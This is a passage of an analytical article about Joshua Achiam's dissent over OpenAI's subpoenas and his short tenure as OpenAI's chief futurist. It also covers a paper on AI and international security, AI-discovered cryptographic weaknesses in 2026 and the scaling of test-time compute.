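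His claim about SB 53 was accurate only in a narrow sense. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Kwon mentioned that OpenAI had signed the European code, so the proposal would probably have excused it from much of the law. Encode had good reason to fight the proposal, even if OpenAI never asked the governor for a veto.

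The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. In that case, Achiam had given the company's leaders an easy opportunity to apologize, and Kwon didn't take it. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never answered its objection. Kwon wrote that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side gathers evidence, "is now closed, and that's that." OpenAI does not seem to have apologized or promised to send narrower subpoenas, so Achiam's criticism had no visible effect on the company's policy.

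### Achiam as a defender of OpenAI

A skeptic could read both episodes as the acts of a company loyalist. In 2018 Achiam confronted Musk, who was already leaving, and his colleagues gave him a prize for it. In 2025 he surrounded his criticism with praise, describing OpenAI's staff as the most "talented, humanist, compassionate people I have ever met". Seven months later, according to Local News Matters, he told the jury that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard and that the company was deeply committed to safety. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quoted said that some people refused to give Achiam any credit for the 2025 posts because they considered speaking out either simply his duty or meaningless.

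That seems too harsh. Achiam was leading a team at OpenAI when he publicly criticized conduct that the chief strategy officer was defending the same day. Mowshowitz, who had attacked his extinction estimate a year earlier, thought he was taking a real risk and that people owed him gratitude. Achiam was also consistent, in that he believed OpenAI was fundamentally good and objected when he thought it was failing to live up to that. But he treated the subpoenas as a lapse, while Calvin thought they were a deliberate tactic. If Calvin was right, appealing to OpenAI's values was unlikely to change much.

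OpenAI does not appear to have punished Achiam for his dissent. It dissolved his team within four months, but nobody has produced evidence connecting this to his dissent, and it trusted him enough to put him in front of a jury the following May. Kwon had also written that employees were free to disagree with the company about regulation. OpenAI could easily allow this kind of dissent because the company could ignore it. Encode and the Midas Project lacked the leverage that employees had in the earlier dispute over nondisparagement agreements, when OpenAI changed course. That dispute involved employees' own shares, so many of the people the company needed to keep had a reason to care.

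Zico Kolter, the chair of the board's safety committee, testified to the jury the day before Achiam did. Lopatto and Field reported that Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. Achiam seems to have had no comparable procedure for contesting a subpoena, and he objected on social media two months after the deputy went to Calvin's house.

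## What the chief futurist was meant to produce, and what appeared

When Achiam criticized OpenAI's subpoenas in October 2025, he stressed that he was speaking for himself. Four months later, speaking to the public became part of his job. He told the OpenAI forum that he would try to be "an open and honest communicator" about what could go wrong with AI as well as what could go right.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a job description. The closest thing to one is Achiam's description of the role in the newsletter that announced it on 11 February 2026 and in the forum talk posted on 26 February.

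### The promises of February 2026

In the newsletter, Achiam wrote that he and Pruet would look for problems early enough for people, scientists and policymakers to start dealing with them. They would also look for good trends that people could speed up if they knew about them. They would share "ideas, articles, and research" about large structural changes and work with experts through the OpenAI Forum, the company's online community of 60,000 people.

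Achiam named two subjects. The first was the unexpected ways AI might interact with world events or with progress in other sciences. He gave the World Wide Web as a precedent. It led to online shopping, but the web and later technologies also let people download guns to 3D printers, moved one country's private data inside another's borders, and gave private firms satellite intelligence that only militaries had possessed. Someone who studied the early web only as a new way to sell things would have missed these effects. The second subject was what happens when people can pay for an AI to think longer about a question, which he expected to affect competition between companies and between nations.

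Achiam was more specific in the forum talk that OpenAI posted. He wanted "some kind of blog type surface area" where he and Pruet would explore one important idea in depth, and he hoped they could do this about every two weeks. He also planned to write detailed explanations of the technology and its strategic consequences, and to develop a vision of a good future that experts could help make more realistic. Inside the company, he planned to join discussions about how OpenAI's technology shows up in the world and argue for the public interest. *Virtual Event*, OpenAI's advance notice for the talk, also mentioned "hands-on experimentation", but Achiam described no experiments that he or Pruet planned to run.

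Most of this is hard to check, since nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Achiam argued well in a meeting. The blog is easier to check because he gave a number, though as a hope rather than a commitment.

### Four kinds of effect

The pieces for the blog were to come from four areas, into which Achiam sorted everything AI might do to the world.

| Area | Examples Achiam gave |
|---|---|
| Social | How people deal with each other, and how they think about themselves when they can talk over their private thoughts with an AI |
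| Economic | Changes in the nature of work |
| Scientific | AI that helps solve open mathematical problems, designs laboratory procedures and contributes to automated laboratories |
| Security | What makes a nation powerful, how it protects itself, and how nations deal with each other |

He gave a shorter list in court in May. According to the trial update that TechYes carried, he was thinking about social, economic and security effects. The update did not mention science.

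Achiam thought the areas were "coupled", so no one could study them separately. If a laboratory uses AI to find a cheaper way to make a material, that scientific change forces firms using the old method to adapt or close. If many people then lose work, they may organize their communities differently and make different art. He found the same pattern in the Industrial Revolution. Machines made food much cheaper to produce, so farming's share of the economy shrank over a couple of centuries. Cities grew richer but filthier, and their residents were sometimes sicker than before, until society agreed on new standards. He hoped people would also agree on standards for AI's side effects.

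His most detailed example was the fall in IBM's share price after talk of an AI product that could write COBOL. This technical change led investors to expect that more people would be able to do work for which customers had depended on IBM, so they sold the shares. Their forecast affected the economy before customers had to change anything. Achiam thought IBM might gain in the end. Whether workers gained too would depend on a social factor, which was who had access to AI tools and knew how to use them.

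He did not extend the example to the fourth area, but a bank that let inexperienced staff rewrite its COBOL code with AI could introduce a flaw for a hostile state to exploit.

As the example shows, the scheme can prompt a researcher to ask what a change in software might do to jobs or national security, but it does not show how large the effect will be, how soon it will arrive, or even whether it will be good or bad for the company concerned. Achiam and the investors started from the same facts and reached opposite conclusions about IBM. To find out who was right, someone would have to follow IBM's COBOL business for several years and compare it with that of its competitors. That work would have suited the new office well, but it could not have been done in two weeks.

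### What had appeared by 24 July 2026

Four public items that can be connected with the role appeared before Achiam's last day, and a fifth appeared afterwards. The dates for the two forum events are when OpenAI posted the recordings.

| Date in 2026 | Item | Contributors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | *AI and International Security* | Pruet, Makanju, Reiber and Achiam | Research paper, completed before the role was public |
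| 11 February | *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* | Achiam | Newsletter article announcing the role |
| 26 February | *OpenAI's Chief Futurist on AGI and What's Next* | Achiam, with Chris Nicholson of OpenAI as host | Forum talk |
| 6 April | *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* | Altman, Achiam and the researcher Adrien Ecoffet, with Nicholson as host | Forum discussion |
| 4 August | *Did We Already Reach AGI?* | Achiam and Theo Jaffee | Interview, posted after Achiam's last day |

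The research paper is the most substantial item, but it is doubtful whether it belongs on the list. OpenAI's newsletter said Achiam had co-authored it "in his new role", and Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, called it "Josh's paper". But Pruet is its first author and Achiam its last. Pruet and colleagues finished it before OpenAI announced the role, and their interviews with senior national security figures must have taken some time, so most of the work probably dates from Achiam's time as head of Mission Alignment.

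The newsletter article is mainly an announcement, so the office's only new public work between 12 February and 24 July was two forum events. Pruet took part in neither event.

The February event was a modest start to working with experts. It lasted about 32 minutes, and Achiam answered two questions from the audience. The second was about the geopolitical effects of computing power, and Nicholson ended the session by saying he wanted to discuss the subject much further in another talk. There is no known record of such a talk. When the forum's site listed both recordings together, the February one had 846 views and the April one had 5,800, so Altman seems to have attracted a much larger audience than Achiam could alone.

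### The April event with Altman

The April discussion accompanied a policy paper that OpenAI had released that morning. The paper, which the speakers called a blueprint, proposed ways to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*, thought it read more like an urgent warning than a thought exercise. Altman credited the company's researchers with writing it. Achiam spoke in support of the paper, but his part in it was unclear from the discussion.

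Achiam did offer ideas of his own in the recording that OpenAI posted. He said people paid too little attention to biological threats to the food supply, and called the subject a hobby horse that he would raise at every chance. Discussion of AI and biology usually concerns diseases that infect people, but an attacker could also do great harm by spreading a crop disease. Achiam thought AI could make it affordable to protect food supplies on a scale that was then too expensive. More generally, he hoped defenders could use AI to make attacks cost so much that attackers had little reason to try.

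Achiam also suggested new institutions. Some would measure the economy in much finer detail, so that governments could respond to a sudden change in one trade or region before it showed up in national figures. Others would sit somewhere between companies and governments and try out new kinds of safety net, because he thought companies had too little public accountability for this and governments moved too slowly. He admitted that he was "spitballing" and that the blueprint did not really cover this. Much of what slows governments down, such as votes, audits and appeals, also makes them accountable, and he did not say which of these the new bodies would do without.

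Achiam said that AI companies should begin by acknowledging that many people were afraid of losing their jobs. The companies should then advocate policies that would support people whatever happened, and only after that discuss with them how to use AI at work. He wanted unions and workers to have a say in those decisions, including decisions about surveillance. This order is sensible, but OpenAI can only advocate a safety net. Until a government built one, workers would still have good reason to be wary of discussing how to use AI in their jobs.

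Any of these ideas would have made a good first article for the planned blog. Achiam had evidently thought about food supplies for some time, and an article could have explained which crops were most at risk, what AI would add to the danger, and what protection would cost.

### The planned pace and the missing articles

Neither the blog nor any article from the series has been found. At one article every two weeks, Achiam and Pruet would have published ten between 26 February and 24 July, or nine by the day Achiam announced his departure. Even if setting up the blog had taken two months, they would have had time for six.

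OpenAI's newsletter was an obvious place for such articles. The weekly had reached 58 issues by mid-June, according to *The Prompt* in the newsletter directory Reletter. The headlines of the five most recent issues covered subjects such as new businesses, child safety laws, biosecurity and computing capacity, and none named Achiam or Pruet. The late February issue, *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, was largely about security, one of the futurist's four areas, but Baker and another colleague, Richard Johnson, signed its main articles.

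People who collected Achiam's ideas had little writing from the period to draw on. *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, a digest by Antoine Buteau, gives 35 lessons with a source for each. Nine come from the February talk, 11 from the August interview, and 15 from Achiam's earlier essays, posts, code and research papers. None comes from an article he wrote as chief futurist. But the digest also leaves out the security paper and the April event, so it is not a complete record of the period.

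The regular public series that Achiam hoped for did not become visible, but this does not show that he and Pruet wrote nothing or that their office was idle. Achiam had his own website and posted a lot on Twitter, where a long post could have served the same purpose as a blog article. He had also said that writing for colleagues was part of a good week. Internal memos would leave no public trace, and neither would any drafts he abandoned when he decided to leave.

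### Staff, money and authority

OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed the chief futurist's staff size, budget, or who Achiam reported to. Pruet was the only colleague OpenAI named. In February, Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* noted that the company had not specified the reporting structure.

The reporting line matters because it determines who hears a warning first. If Achiam reported to Altman, he could take an unwelcome finding to the person who could act on it. If he reported to the Global Affairs department, which handles OpenAI's relations with governments, his manager would also have had to consider how it would look in Washington. Global Affairs published the newsletter that introduced him, and Nicholson, who hosted both forum events, worked there. This suggests that Achiam cooperated closely with the department, but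 it doesn't show that he belonged to it.

An office's budget limits the kind of work it can do. Two people with a small travel budget can interview former officials and write a good paper, but they would struggle to test whether a new model makes attacks on crops easier, because that takes biologists, access to the model and computing power. OpenAI did publish figures for other work of this sort. At the end of the April event, Nicholson announced fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credit for OpenAI's models, for people studying the blueprint's questions. He did not connect the program with Achiam's office.

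OpenAI also gave no sign that the chief futurist had any authority over products. As in his previous job, Achiam seems to have relied on persuasion. If he and Pruet had found that a model made an attack on the food supply easier, they could have told the Preparedness team and tried to persuade its leaders to run tests. Nothing public suggests that they could have required the tests or delayed the model.

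### A foresight office or an advisory title

One reason to take the role seriously as a foresight office is that its people, a specialist in nuclear weapons and intelligence and an experienced AI safety researcher, had already produced research together. Robbin Laird, a defense analyst, wrote on 16 February that the paper by Pruet and colleagues might become a "landmark document", because major AI laboratories rarely try to map how their own technology could change the balance of power. Altman also gave Achiam a place beside him when presenting the company's ideas on superintelligence.

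On this view, the lack of formal power is not a serious objection. A forecaster can be useful without making decisions, as long as the people who make them read the forecasts. Research on the next twenty years also takes time, and Achiam announced his departure less than five months after the role was announced. Publishing so little in five months would not be a concern for a new university department.

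Critics thought the title was empty. 吕 called it a nominal post concerned with distant questions about society and civilization, but based this partly on Achiam losing a right to review products, which he probably never had. OpenAI's own publications support the criticism better. On 26 May, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the leaders of Congress to ask for more government computing power for national security, a subject very close to the second one Achiam had chosen in February. The letter used the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, Pruet's former laboratory, as its model. Yet Lehane signed it alone and mentioned neither Pruet nor Achiam. Companies often send such letters under one executive's name, so the two may have helped with the draft. If so, OpenAI passed up an easy chance to show that its futurists influenced its policy.

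A comparison with the chief economist supports the same conclusion. He gained a group of researchers when OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, Achiam received a similar-sounding title, but Pruet was the only member of his old team who the company said would work with him, and it did not identify Pruet as a former member.

The critics have the stronger case on power, because everything Achiam said about his influence concerned persuasion. On the quality of the work, the foresight reading depends heavily on a paper finished before the role began. That paper is good evidence of what Achiam and Pruet could do together, but weak evidence of what the new title added. More useful evidence would include a product that OpenAI changed or a test that it ran because of something the futurists had found, but neither Achiam nor the company seems to have named one.

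## The paper on AI and international security

Pruet and colleagues finished the paper five days before OpenAI announced Achiam's new role. Most writing on AI and national security deals with particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons, but they asked how AI might change relations between countries more generally. They expected the largest effects to be indirect, and compared AI to the marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for sailors to work out their longitude. The chronometer's makers wanted to help merchant ships, but it also let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

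The paper avoids predicting when AI will reach any particular ability. It aims to identify the technical questions whose answers would most help governments plan, so its scenarios illustrate why a question matters.

### The interviews and their limits

Pruet and colleagues reviewed published work by writers ranging from those who see AI as a normal technology to those who think a small lead could be decisive. They thanked 18 people for interviews, including H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser; Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense; and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND.

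Pruet and colleagues' interviews were most useful on how hard it is to change large organizations. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone facing a feast with their jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said that decision-makers heard both that AI would end the human race and that it couldn't add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the outcome.

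The sample was narrow. Everyone on the list seems to have been American, which is a particular weakness in a paper about how rival countries might misjudge each other. Three were senior managers at Los Alamos, Pruet's previous employer, and one was OpenAI's chief economist. Nine of the ten people thanked for reading the draft worked at OpenAI. Pruet and colleagues did not publish their questions or say how many interviewees shared each concern, so readers can't tell whether a concern was common or came from one person.

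The paper also reports no new measurements of OpenAI's models, although it was written by people at one of the few organizations that could have made them. The interviews are therefore a reasonable source of questions but provide little evidence for answering them.

### Three pathways

Pruet and colleagues sorted AI's effects into three pathways and examined one question in each.

| Pathway | Question they examined | Other questions they listed |
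|---|---|---|
| Deterrence and the use of force | How will AI speed up or disrupt science that matters for war? | Will AI make biological, chemical and cyber attacks cheaper? When could it devise better strategies than people? |
| Resources for national power | Will unequal computing capacity make countries unequal in power? | How will the cost of training and running the best models change? |
| Understanding rivals | Will AI shorten the time for which governments can keep secrets? | Will AI force faster decisions? Could a country make major discoveries inside a data center without anyone outside noticing? |

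Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring losses greater than the gains. It depends partly on science, because a discovery can make a defense useless. Pruet and colleagues noted that the United States spent about $78.1 billion on defense research in 2016, more than seven times as much as all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, combined. Private American investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the biggest cloud companies were spending several times that on computing infrastructure in 2025. They concluded that an effort as large as governments' own defense research would give those governments a tool for speeding up science. But the comparison shows only that a lot of money is going into AI, and much of the computing infrastructure serves customers whose work is unrelated to physics.

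Experts disagreed about whether AI would speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive hoped to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warned that AI could slow science down if good predictions let researchers hold on to bad theories longer. Pruet and colleagues thought the case for acceleration was getting stronger, but said hardly anyone had measured the effect.

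On resources, they recalled that German chemists had found a way to make explosives without natural saltpeter. AI might similarly find substitutes for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Such substitutes would make the country that found them more secure, but could weaken alliances that depended on the old supply. Most of their discussion of resources, however, was about computing power.

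The third pathway is harder to call good or bad. Knowing more about a rival may keep a government from attacking out of fear or missing a real threat, but it may also reveal a weakness that the government is tempted to exploit.

### The submarine example

The paper's best-known example is submarines that carry nuclear missiles. They deter an attack because an enemy that destroyed every missile on land would still face retaliation from boats it could not find. The United States plans twelve new ones, the Columbia class. Laird, the defense analyst who called the paper a possible landmark, writes that they are due to operate until the 2080s.

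Pruet and colleagues imagined that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Each year then brings ten years of progress at the old pace. If *t* is the calendar year, science has reached the level that planners would have expected in the year

*2030 + 10 × (t − 2030)*

| Calendar year | Level expected at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 |
| 2032 | 2050 |
| 2035 | 2080 |
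| 2040 | 2130 |

By 2040, before the twelfth boat's first deployment, sensing science would be about fifty years ahead of the level that planners expected when the boats retired. (Laird describes the 2040 level as that of the end of the century, which is about thirty years too low.)

The problem would arise even if the speedup were less than tenfold. If research only doubled in speed, it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2080 by 2055, and a boat designed to last until 2080 would spend its final 25 years facing better sensors than its designers had planned for.

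Pruet and colleagues also described how faster science might improve detection. A submarine's metal hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field. Superconductors can detect very small distortions, but existing ones need extreme cooling. Researchers were using AI to look for materials that work at higher temperatures, which would make it practical to spread many sensors across the sea, but no one had confirmed a breakthrough. Other researchers were using AI to pick out faint signals from noise.

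Even a century of progress might extend a magnetic sensor's range less than expected. A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive detects it from only about ten times as far away, and the sea's natural magnetic noise reduces that gain. The same science could also help designers hide submarines.

In an earlier paper, Pruet, Generous and colleagues argued that AI should speed up science much more than it speeds up the building of weapons. If so, a rival that discovered an excellent sensor in 2040 would still need years to manufacture it and install it across an ocean, which makes a sudden collapse of deterrence unlikely. The longer-term problem would remain, because the rival could finish its network while the submarines still had decades of service left.

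The rival would also have to find nearly every boat. In a podcast summarized in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two researchers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace say that AI may improve an attacker's abilities but that near-certainty of success remains extremely hard to achieve. If ten submarines are at sea and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of locating each, it has only a 60% chance of locating them all. At 99% for each, it still has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one.

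Deterrence can become less stable without failing completely, though. Shanahan, one of the paper's interviewees, is cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* for the view that reliable detection of submarines could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. In her introduction to the podcast, Luisa Rodriguez said that the Carnegie researchers also expected AI to encourage arms races and riskier nuclear postures, even if deterrence survived. A navy might adopt such a posture because it feared that its submarines had become detectable, even if they had not.

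### Social and technological secrets

Pruet and colleagues divided secrets into two kinds. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. Technological secrets concern the physical world and include algorithms and the physics behind weapons.

An AI could expose a social secret by inference, without a spy or a leak. Given enough data on how ministers behave, what they say in public and what happens afterwards, it might work out roughly what they said in private. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use patterns in American operations to find American forces.

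A technological secret is vulnerable because anyone clever enough can discover it independently. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a key. It kept the method secret for years, until academics described the idea publicly. An AI could also discover such a secret without stealing any documents.

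The difference affects how a government could respond. A government can change a war plan that a rival has guessed, or act to mislead the rival, but it can't change the physics of its weapons. A rival can test whether an algorithm works, but may never be able to confirm a guess about a cabinet meeting. A government that trusted a mistaken guess could start a crisis over a plan that never existed.

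AI could make existing secrets harder to keep and new discoveries harder to detect at the same time. For example, one country might secretly discover a flaw in its rival's encryption and read the rival's messages. If the rival's AI then finds the same flaw, the first country loses its secret without knowing it, because the discovery took place inside a data center and left nothing for a satellite to photograph. The rival can then send false messages, knowing that someone is reading them.

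This works best for code-breaking, where a discovery can be useful as soon as someone writes the software. A country that discovers a new way to detect submarines must still build and install the equipment, and its rivals may notice.

Pruet and colleagues were also worried about time. Peter Shor published a method for breaking common encryption with a quantum computer in 1994, and about twenty years later the US standards agency, NIST, announced a competition to find replacements. Some American secrets have to last fifty or seventy-five years. If a diplomat sends one in 2026, an enemy can store the encrypted message and keep trying to read it until 2076 or later, and better encryption in 2040 would not protect it. They therefore thought that testing existing models was not enough and that governments also need some warning of what later models will be able to uncover.

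### What the paper recommended

The recommendations were mostly for more research. Pruet and colleagues called for large, careful studies of how much the best models speed up science, and for better ways to forecast AI's effect on secrecy. They wanted AI laboratories, universities and governments to work together on these questions, and said that no existing program could coordinate this work. OpenAI had started a series of conferences to help build a research community. The paper's interviews also suggested that officials and military officers needed safe settings to try the technology themselves.

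They thought it mattered little whether much more capable AI was two years away or ten, because institutions would take more than ten years to adapt.

Following this advice would require very little of OpenAI. Pruet and colleagues did not name a study for the company to run or a date for it to publish anything. They wrote that AI companies "are not responsible for international security", although they gave the companies an essential role in supplying technical knowledge. They hoped that better knowledge would lead to more responsible decisions about releasing models, but did not say what finding should make a company delay a release.

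### Capability overhang and the cost of waiting

The paper warned of "false stability", in which a situation seems calm only because nobody knows enough to act. If scientists can't say whether AI will undermine a country's defenses, expensive changes to those defenses look premature, so nobody makes them.

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, developed this idea in the newsletter issue where Achiam announced his new role. She argued that the wide range of plausible futures was itself a strategic danger, because it gave governments more room to miscalculate. Governments would be tempted to wait for better evidence while their competitors learned by using AI.

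Baker connected this with "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions use them for. An army might have an excellent planning model for two years and use it only for paperwork. If it then reorganized its supply lines around the model within six months, its rivals' estimates of how fast it could move would be wrong, even though nobody had invented anything. Baker feared that such changes could shift the balance of power between countries faster than planners expected.

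OpenAI had been using the same idea to sell AI. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 January, defined the overhang in terms of the value that people, businesses and countries were failing to get from AI. Three days later Osborne (2026), who ran OpenAI for Countries, which offers the company's services to governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* that some countries risked falling behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. The accompanying report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026), told countries to make better use of existing models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, then made the case to businesses, and Fortune (2026) quoted her as writing that the heaviest users used seven times as much "intelligence" as the average user.

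The German technology outlet heise online, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, called the report's warning partly an advertisement and said that greater use would mainly benefit OpenAI. OpenAI treated it as a problem that 19% of its business users had never tried data analysis, but heise online said some of them may have had no data to analyze.

A commercial motive doesn't make Baker wrong, and Danzig had also told Pruet and colleagues that adoption mattered more than the technology. A stronger objection is that Baker discussed only one way to narrow an overhang, which is for institutions to adopt AI faster. Laboratories can also release new capabilities more slowly, and her employer had more control over that than over adoption.

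Moving early can also cause the miscalculation that she wanted to avoid. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a post in Eric Drexler's newsletter, points out that what one country regards as reasonable hedging may look like aggression to another. If every government hurries because its rivals might be learning faster, all of them may end up less safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, made a related complaint about a different OpenAI document. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objected to treating scientific uncertainty as permission to "continue racing at full speed".

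Baker's argument is most convincing for precautions that take years and threaten nobody, such as replacing weak encryption. It is much less convincing for putting an unreliable model into a nuclear command system, because waiting for better evidence could prevent an accident. She asked governments to use AI responsibly but did not distinguish between these cases.

### Responses from outside OpenAI

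Laird seems to have written the most detailed public response. A day after his first article, he published *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (Laird, 2026), in which he used the paper to support his own theory. He argued that Cold War governments managed crises within a fairly predictable system, where they could count missiles and watch armies mobilize. AI, he argued, would make change so fast and so hard to observe that governments would have to manage chaos instead. He recommended spare capacity, continual adaptation and more authority for people below the top.

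Laird was more certain than the paper justified. Pruet and colleagues had asked whether AI would greatly speed up military science, but Laird wrote that the predictable era "is ending". His first article also wrongly listed OpenAI's chief economist, an interviewee, as an author. It counted former defense secretaries among the interviewees, but the closest match on the list is a former deputy.

Laird's most interesting suggestion was that governments might gain more from openness as secrets became harder to keep, because rivals who understand each other are less likely to escalate by accident. Openness would be easier for some things than others. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but they could not learn from the count what the owner had discovered with them.

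The subject was not new, either. Horowitz (2026), whom Pruet and colleagues had interviewed, wrote in March that a growing number of studies over the previous five years had assessed AI's effects on global politics. The paper stood out mainly because an AI company had published it.

### Code-breaking as a test

Pruet and colleagues listed code-breaking among the advances that could upset deterrence, because a country that can read or forge its rival's messages can mislead that rival in a crisis. They called it an open question whether AI could make surprising discoveries of this sort, and by the end of 2026 AI had made several.

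In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used a model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model developed and checked the result in about 60 hours. The result reduced the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

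On 30 November Anthropic published more results, this time on lattice cryptography, which relies on certain problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions being hard to solve. NIST's main new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use grids with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient but may also help an attacker. Some cryptographers had long been uneasy about this structure. A post on *The cr.yp.to blog* (2026) argued that no expert would still recommend ideal lattices, a closely related kind, as a foundation for security.

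Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, described the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial. If the number of structured components stays fixed, the time grows roughly like *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. The table compares this growth with exponential growth, using two invented attacks that require the same amount of computation at *n* = 256.

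| *n* | Exponential attack, 2^(n/4) | Quasi-polynomial attack, n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

Making the components larger therefore adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the two standards, many more than older attacks that are already impractical. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the attacker's advantage from larger components does not apply to them directly.

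CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in those standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no real-world risk to current security. Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

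These results answer part of the paper's question by showing that AI can now make original discoveries in a field with military importance, though the lattice attack has not given any country an advantage. They are weaker evidence about submarines, because a magnetic sensor still has to be tested at sea. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof at a desk, which suits AI well, as Generous and colleagues had noted when they used code-breaking as an example.

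A separate set of discoveries, still mostly secret, is closer to what Pruet and colleagues feared. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They did not affect NIST's new standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

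These weaknesses are technological secrets in the paper's sense. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asked whether the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking agency, found them first. Only people with access to classified information can say. If the agency did, AI companies exposed a government secret without stealing anything, much as academics once rediscovered GCHQ's invention.

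The companies reacted faster than the paper's history of encryption would suggest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods and that they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of taking several more years. They can move this quickly because NIST had already spent years preparing replacements. The move will not protect messages that enemies have already copied. In a notice quoted by Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

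By 6 December the NSA was considering limits on this kind of research, including security clearances for sensitive work and restrictions on what commercial users could do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Such rules might delay the spread of the discoveries, but they can't stop a foreign laboratory from making the same discoveries independently. Two American companies had separately found weaknesses within a few months, and they warned in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

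## Computing power as a source of national strength

Achiam made test-time compute the second theme of his work as chief futurist. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computing power a model uses while it works on a question, as distinct from the computing power used to train it. In the newsletter that introduced the role, Achiam described it as getting an AI to think longer by using more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Anthropic model that weakened the HAWK signature scheme, for example, worked for about 60 hours to find and check its result. Achiam expected test-time compute to affect contests between nations, among other things.

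The claim about nations holds only if more thinking produces better decisions and the country with more computing power gains enough from them to worry its rivals. There is good evidence that more thinking helps with some kinds of problem, but much less about how it affects rivalry between countries.

### Why more thinking helps

In the forum talk that OpenAI recorded, Achiam compared a model's quick answer to a gut reaction. He said ten seconds of thought won't improve a weather report, but on a hard mathematical problem that time lets the model explore and compare several possibilities. He added that researchers had more work to do before models could turn very long thinking into correspondingly better results.

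The simplest way to use more computing power is to have a model attempt the same problem repeatedly. Suppose each attempt is independent and has a 2% chance of success, and a computer can check the answers. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.98ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The second hundred attempts take as much computing power as the first hundred but raise the chance of getting at least one right answer by only about 11 percentage points. A hundred attempts produce about two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and a user who can't check them won't know which are right.

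Repeated attempts help less on real problems than this calculation suggests. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that an AI model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults when it had one attempt at each, and 56% when it had 250. If every fault had been equally hard, ten attempts would have fixed 82%. Presumably some faults were easy for the model and others were nearly impossible, even with many attempts. On tasks without an automatic check, the researchers had to choose an answer by majority vote or by another model's scores, and these methods improved little after several hundred attempts.

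A model can also use its computing power for one long chain of reasoning, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. OpenAI's charts, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reproduces, use a logarithmic scale for the same reason. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If ten times the computing power adds ten percentage points, adding thirty points takes a thousand times as much.

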